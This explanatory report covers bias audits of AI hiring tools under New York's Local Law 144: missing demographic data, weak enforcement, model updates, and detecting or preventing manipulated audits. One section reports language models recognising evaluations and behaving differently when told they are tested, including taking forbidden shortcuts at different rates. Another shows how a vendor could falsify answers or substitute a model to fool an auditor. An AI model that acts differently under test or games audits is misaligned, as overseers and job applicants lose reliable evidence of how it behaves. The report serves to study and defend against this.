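Suppose the audit knows of *n* applicants from one group, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants didn't state their race. Gerchick and colleagues assume that all *x* might belong to this group. If the tool rejected all of them, the group's true selection rate is *s* out of *n* + *x*. If the tool selected all of them, the rate is *s* + *x* out of *n* + *x*. The true rate therefore lies between these limits:

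$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, the tool selected 40 of 100 known Black applicants, the race of 50 applicants is unknown, and the top group's rate is 0.5. The audit reports a ratio of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. The lower limit for the selection rate is 40/150, or 0.27, and the upper limit is 90/150, or 0.6. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. (At the upper end, Black applicants would become the most selected group, and the other group's ratio would be 0.83.)

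By this method, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits could be below 0.8, though that doesn't mean 70% probably are. The researchers say it's unlikely that all the missing people belong to one group, and they chose the assumption partly because it was the least restrictive and the easiest to explain.

They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. In the example, if Black people are a fifth of the known applicants, 10 of the 50 unknown applicants would be Black. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%. But the assumption may be too optimistic, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

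An auditor could narrow the range without guessing anyone's race, because the employer knows whom the tool selected, even among applicants who didn't give their race. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report the selection rate for this group. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 applicants whose race is unknown, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants is 40/130, which assumes that all 30 rejected people were Black and none of the 20 selected people were. The highest possible rate is 60/120, which assumes the reverse.

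| What the auditor assumes about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All could be Black, and the tool could have selected any number | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| All could be Black, and the tool selected 20 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 10 are Black, and the tool could have selected any number of them | 0.73 | 0.91 |

These calculations keep the top group's rate at 0.5, but some of the unknown applicants could belong to that group and change its rate. If the top group has 100 known applicants, the ratio in the first row could fall to 0.52 if 12 selected unknown applicants belong to the top group and 38 rejected ones belong to the other. The difference is small here, but it could be much larger if the top group were small. An auditor who publishes such a range should therefore state which rates stayed fixed.

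### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, covering its work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had examined published audits from 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

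*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists these problems as concerning the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, so their firm has a stake in how the city enforces the law.

The 17 problems are potential violations, and DCWP might have been able to answer some of them. But the agency had made little use of its own formal procedures or of the technical help available from the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell University and the ACLU of employers that had posted an audit, so reviewing them could find bad audits but not employers that had no audit.

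DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing.

Misdirected calls only partly explain the low number of complaints. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit, but applicants can do that only if they know the employer used one. An employer that has wrongly decided that the law doesn't apply won't send a notice, so its applicants are the least likely to find out.

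In June 2025, DCWP's then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a city council committee that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for that (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". Given what happened to the test calls, the lack of complaints is very weak evidence that employers were complying.

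In its response to the comptroller, the agency said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the comptroller's staff had found, though it might look at some.

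Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives DCWP no power to look for violations on its own initiative, but the comptroller's staff concluded that the law does allow this and that the agency rarely does it. If the comptroller's staff are right, DCWP's refusal is a choice about priorities, which a new commissioner could reverse.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. The law firm WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and plan how they would respond to an inquiry. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees,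 under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

It is unclear whether the city has penalized anyone under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. The comptroller's staff described enforcement actions as rare and lacking follow-up to make sure companies had fixed the problem.

### Which problems another law would share

Several of these failures come from choices that another legislature could make differently. A law could cover every tool that scores or rejects applicants, whatever weight the employer gives to the result, and require the employer to register an audit with the agency before using the tool. The agency would still have to find employers that used unregistered tools, but a missing audit would then clearly be a violation. A public register would also preserve old audits and save researchers from searching hundreds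 of websites.

A law could easily rule out the weakest audits. It could ban random scores by requiring test data to consist of applications the tool has scored. It could also require audits to report the tool's version number, the dates of the data, each employer's share of a pooled sample and the results at the cut-offs employers use. Gerchick and colleagues recommend many of these changes and also want audits to cover traits such as age and disability. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had helped keep those traits out of the New York law and shape its definition of a covered tool, so better-drafted laws would meet opposition elsewhere too.

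Auditors have trouble getting access to vendors partly because, as Wright and colleagues point out, a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A national or European law could require vendors to give auditors data, as the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to do.

Missing demographic data would be a problem for any audit law, because applicants can refuse to give their race. Forcing them to give it would create another problem. A legislature could let auditors estimate race from names and addresses, which New York forbids, but wrong estimates would distort the audit's ratios.

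The tradeoff between pooled and separate results is just as hard to avoid. Pooling results across jobs can hide bias in one job, but separate results are noisy. If a tool selects 50% of every group and a job has 30 Black applicants, chance alone will often put their selection rate anywhere between 32% and 68%. Compared with a group whose rate is exactly 50%, their impact ratio could be as low as 0.64 even though the tool is fair. An audit law can require both kinds of result and a margin of error, but separate results will still be noisy for small employers because they have few applicants.

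A law that requires companies to publish evidence against themselves also gives them a reason not to look for it. A legislature could offer a "safe harbour" that prevents anyone from using a properly conducted audit to sue the employer. More employers might then publish honest results, but rejected applicants would lose one of the few pieces of evidence they can get without going to court. As a compromise, employers could send full results to the regulator in confidence, provided the regulator had staff who could interpret them.

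## Why some AI systems resist testing

Better rules would fix many of the faults in New York's bias audits, but even a careful test can mislead reviewers about how a hiring tool treats real applicants. The tool's failures may be too rare for the test to catch, or the tool may behave differently under the employer's actual instructions. The vendor may replace the model a week after the audit, and a dishonest vendor can show the auditor a model that no employer uses.

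### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose a reviewer puts 1,000 CVs through the CV scorer and finds no failures, such as a misread CV or a result that changes with the applicant's name. If each CV has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewer looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

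Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the reviewer can't rule out 3,000 failures among a million applicants. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean tests.

The limit also assumes that the test CVs resemble real ones. Suppose 2% of applicants upload a phone photo of a printed CV, and the software misreads half of these. The true failure rate is 1%, but a reviewer who tests only tidy PDFs will never see a failure. The best remedy is to draw the test CVs at random from recent applications. A random 1,000 would include about 20 photos, and the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in 23,000. The reviewer can then add more CVs of the rarer kinds, since 20 photos are too few to measure their failure rate precisely.

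A reviewer can also search for failures. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had a language model play people of different races, gender identities or political views in everyday situations, such as deciding whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. If the groups' choices didn't differ, a program could rewrite the scenario and try again, up to three times. This search found 506 scenarios in which the groups differed significantly. It started from 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, and four attempts at each would produce about 150 such results by chance, so most of the 506 are probably real. But as the researchers point out, a search like this can't show how common the problem is, so a reviewer still needs the random sample to measure that.

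### Bias that appears with realistic instructions

When a language model scores CVs from written instructions, small changes to those instructions can change who gets an interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real IT résumés, changing the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open models tested showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11.

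Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A reviewer could not have predicted this pattern from the simple test.

All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps remained after they removed it from the prompt. Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so an employer using such a prompt could face a disparate treatment claim.

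The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer that kept these explanations as proof of fair treatment would have plausible reasons on file for decisions that were actually biased.

Removing the names may not help either, because models can infer race from details such as membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that nine open-weight models inferred applicants' sociocultural background from 620 résumés with an overall success rate of about 76%, even though the résumés listed identical languages.

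Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internals. While a model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for, say, Black and white candidates, which gave them a direction **u** along which the two groups differ. They then moved every activation **v** to the midpoint *b* between the groups on that direction and left the rest alone:

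$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u} - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet can't edit its activations, so only the company that runs the model could apply this fix.

The study was limited to résumés from one occupation, two races and two sexes, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. The models it tested are also old now. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, with applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. This is good news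 about the newer models, but it doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and the older models had also looked fair with simple prompts.

Some of the effects an audit measures come from how the audit is set up. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places on average, an effect comparable to or larger than any they found for race or sex. An auditor who always listed the men first could mistake the effect of list order for sexism.

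The best remedy is to test the employer's complete prompt, with the real job description and selection target, and to rotate the order of candidates. Planting a bias of known size also helps, because checking whether the test detects it shows how large a bias the test could have missed. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their medical rankings, they recovered 0.48 of a planted difference of 0.50 places but could not reliably tell differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

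### Random scores and silent updates

Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero should in principle make the model choose the most likely word every time. Vohra and Ravikiran used zero where they could, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee identical answers. Two of the services they used also added randomness that they could not control.

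Random variation between runs matters most near the cut-off. If an applicant's score averages 79 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 2, and the cut-off is 80, the applicant passes about 31% of the time. Two equally good applicants who both average 79 will get different results about 43% of the time. A reviewer who runs each CV once may suspect discrimination when this happens, or may miss a small real bias because of the noise.

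Scoring each CV 16 times and averaging the results cuts the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5, which is enough to detect fairly small differences. But the employer scores each CV only once, so the average describes the model better than it describes what happens to applicants. An audit report should therefore also give the share of decisions that change when the auditor scores the same CV again.

Updates are a bigger problem because they can change the direction of a bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models with paired résumés and found that the racial gap reversed between generations. The older bias favoured white candidates, but every model from 2024 or later either showed no gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while the newer models favoured women or neither sex. If a vendor replaced GPT-3.5-turbo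 with a newer model without telling its customers, an employer could rely for the rest of the year on an audit that was wrong about which sex the tool favoured.

Outsiders often can't tell that a system has changed. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice. Sharma and Molamohammadi object that the rules for hiring tools treat them as fixed and allow for yearly audits, although vendors keep updating their software and employers keep adjusting their cut-offs. They find no guidance on whether a series of small changes requires a new audit.

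An audit should expire when the system changes, as well as after a fixed period. This requires a record of the version of every component, the prompt, the cut-off and the date of each change. The employer can also keep 500 reference CVs and rerun them after each update. If every result stays the same, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.6% on the share of decisions that changed, provided that the reference CVs resemble current applications. If the tool's scores vary randomly between runs, some results will change even without an update, so the employer should first run the old version twice to see how many. If many more change after the update, the employer needs a new audit.

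### Bias that arises between components

A CV scorer may consist of several products. A parser extracts jobs and dates from each CV, a second program ranks the candidates, and the employer's own system applies the cut-off. Each part can pass its own test even if the combined system is biased.

Suppose 1,000 applicants born in the country and 1,000 born abroad are equally qualified, and 300 in each group deserve a score between 80 and 90. The parser reads ten fields from each CV. It doesn't recognise some foreign date formats, so it loses one field, a five-year job, from 30% of the foreign-born applicants' CVs. This lowers each affected applicant's score by 10 points.

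| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Parser alone | Reads 100% of fields correctly for people born in the country and 97% for people born abroad |
| Ranking program alone, with correct data | 300 from each group score above 80, a ratio of 1 |
| Whole system with a cut-off of 80 | 300 and 210 pass, a ratio of 0.70 |

The parser's maker could call 97% a good result, and the ranking company could call its product fair. The employer chose the cut-off score without knowing that some scores were 10 points too low.

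Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that existing laws make this worse because they assume one company controls the whole process. Rules for employers, like New York's, apply to companies that can't inspect the software, while a vendor can't see how each customer has set it up. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may hold applicant data that an auditor needs, but they aren't required to share it.

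They also claim that no single party could audit the combined system even if everyone cooperated. That seems too pessimistic about finding a gap, because the employer could send matched test CVs through the whole system and count who passes, without understanding any of the parts. The claim is more convincing about finding the cause, but cooperation would help a lot there too. If someone entered the data from the 2,000 CVs by hand, bypassing the parser, the ratio would return to 1 and everyone would know to examine the parser.

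Under Title VII, the employer remains the obvious party to sue. A complainant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but if the elements of a process can't be separated for analysis, a court can treat the whole process as one practice. An employer therefore can't escape liability merely because its software's components are too intertwined to analyze separately. The vendor may also be liable if it acts as the employer's agent, as the judge in the Workday case held, but the maker of a parser that only extracts dates might not qualify as an agent.

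It makes sense to give one company, usually the employer, the duty to test the whole system. A small employer may lack the bargaining power to make a large vendor cooperate, so the law would also have to require vendors to cooperate.

### Showing the auditor a different model

A company that knows which questions come from an auditor can answer those questions differently. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited by Godinot and colleagues, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scam adverts in its Ad Library, a public database of adverts. Meta then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, which made the platform look much better to the regulators than it was.

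Changing a few answers can be enough to hide a bias. Suppose an auditor sends the CV scorer applications from 200 men and 200 women, and 40 men and 20 women pass. If the company changes 12 of the women's rejections to passes, 32 women pass and the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.80. The company has falsified only 3% of its 400 answers. Godinot and colleagues give a general formula for the minimum number of changes when the auditor measures the gap in percentage points:

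$$\text{changes} \ge (\text{true gap} - \text{permitted gap}) \times \text{size of the smaller group}$$

With 200 people in each group, each changed answer moves the gap by half a percentage point, so hiding one point takes two changes. If the sample had 380 men and 20 women, changing the answers for two women could hide ten points. Auditors should therefore keep the groups about equal in size.

The auditor can catch some of this by mixing in applications whose true results are already known, for instance from having submitted them to the live tool as an ordinary applicant. If the company can't recognise the *k* known applications and changes *m* of *n* answers, the chance that it changes at least one of the known ones is

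$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

If a company changes 12 of 400 answers, an auditor with 20 known applications has a 46% chance of catching it, and an auditor with 100 has a 95% chance. If the company changes only two answers, the chance with 20 known applications falls to about 10%.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) adds that manipulation is easier when the company sees all the questions before answering any, because it can choose the most useful answers to change. Sending applications one at a time makes this harder. Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger defence, in which the company must score a much larger set, say 10,000 applications, and commit to its answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them using an encryption method that hides its selection from the company. The company can no longer pick 12 convenient answers to change. Changing the same 3% across the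 full set would require falsifying about 300, and the researchers prove that this kind of protocol makes cheating harder to do and easier to detect.

But the company could build a separate, fairer model and use it for all 10,000. Every answer would then be consistent, but the auditor would be testing a model that the company never uses on applicants. The auditor can't detect the substitution from the answers alone, no matter how many questions they send. They need outside information to compare the answers with, such as known results from the live tool.

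*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company using a large, flexible model can always game an audit that relies only on questions and answers, without losing much accuracy. The paper recommends that regulators get deeper access to the model or require some form of certification.

These papers describe how a dishonest company could cheat in this way, but none shows that vendors of hiring tools do. An honest company can create the same problem by accident, for example by giving the auditor a demonstration version with newer software.

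### Models that recognise tests

A language model may also recognise a test without any help from the company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models before release, warned in its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make such models possible to oversee are weakening. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the weakening has been faster than they expected.

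These tests concerned the safety of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. They don't show that hiring tools behave differently when an auditor tests them. A conventional CV scorer that adds up weights on 300 features has no way to recognise a test.

The percentages also depend heavily on the method. Anthropic reported that 43% of its automated audit transcripts for the same model showed signs of test awareness that seemed connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt chosen because it revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could work no better than chance on another model.

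Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what would be expected if models behaved better to pass them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description made the results worse. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two earlier studies that also found little effect in most models.

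In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a programming task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then took forbidden shortcuts in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate hardly changed. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that results from one version may not apply to the next.

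The most relevant evidence for hiring comes from Vohra and Ravikiran, who showed models four identical applications under different names. They later asked the models what the request had been for, and 89% of the answers described it as a fairness or bias test. The models also ranked all four candidates equally. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties probably reflect identical qualifications rather than an attempt to hide a preference.

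The best remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. When Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models said without being asked that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time. Researchers who test human employers take similar care, because recruiters who notice an experiment may discriminate less. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), researchers sent four résumés to each advertised job but never more than one a day.

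### Checking the tool while employers use it

Several of these problems arise because tests differ from real use, so it helps to check real decisions as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes this argument about advanced AI in general. It describes tests before release as necessary but recommends putting more weight on live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A regulator of hiring tools could choose among four methods.

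| Method | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in use | Unrealistic tests, updates, and bias between components | The harm happens before anyone sees it, and small groups take a long time to measure |
| Logged decisions | Uncertainty about which version, prompt and cut-off an applicant met | The company writes the log and could leave things out |
| Surprise sampling | Preparation for an announced audit, and many substituted models | Very rare failures, and anything outside the inspector's legal powers |
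| Cryptographic proof of which model ran | Substitution of a different model | Whether the model is fair and whether its input was correct |

Monitoring usually means recalculating each group's selection rate every month. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply each month, and an update lowers the women's pass rate from 20% to 15% but leaves the men's at 20%. The chance of finding a significant difference would be only about even with one month's data and about 95% with three months' data. By then, the update would have kept about 75 women off the shortlist.

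Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If an employer tests a perfectly fair tool every month at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result in a year is 46%. A stricter monthly threshold of about 0.4% brings the yearly chance back to 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. It seems sensible to respond to a weak signal with a quick check, such as rerunning the reference CVs, and to investigate fully only when the signal is strong.

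To make such an investigation possible, the employer needs to log the input, the versions of the components, the prompt, the score, the cut-off and what the recruiter did for each application. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, so a regulator shouldn't assume that these records exist. The company could also send the regulator a daily digital fingerprint of the log. If anyone later edited an entry, the log would no longer match its fingerprint, though this wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start.

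Surprise sampling checks whether logged decisions match those of the model that the vendor gave the auditor. An inspector picks 200 of last week's decisions at random and runs the same CVs through the audited model. If the deployed and audited models would disagree on 3% of applicants, the inspector has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one difference. If they would disagree on 0.5%, the chance is 63%. The method is inexpensive, and the vendor can't prepare for it by recognising test CVs, because the applicants are real. Its main weakness is that an agency such as the EEOC would normally need a charge before it could legally demand the records.

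Cryptographic proof addresses the substitution more directly. The company registers a fingerprint of its model, then attaches a "zero-knowledge proof" to each score. The proof lets anyone verify, without seeing the model's weights, that the registered model produced that score. Godinot and colleagues note that such methods require the company's cooperation and may take a lot of computing power. The company can instead run the model on secure hardware that confirms which software is running, but the regulator then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

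Even a perfect proof verifies only the calculation, not the data used in it. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) makes this point about joint audits, where proofs can confirm that the auditors added up their figures correctly but not that the figures were true. In the earlier example, where the parser deleted five years of work from some foreign applicants' CVs, a cryptographic proof would still confirm that the registered model had scored those incomplete records correctly.
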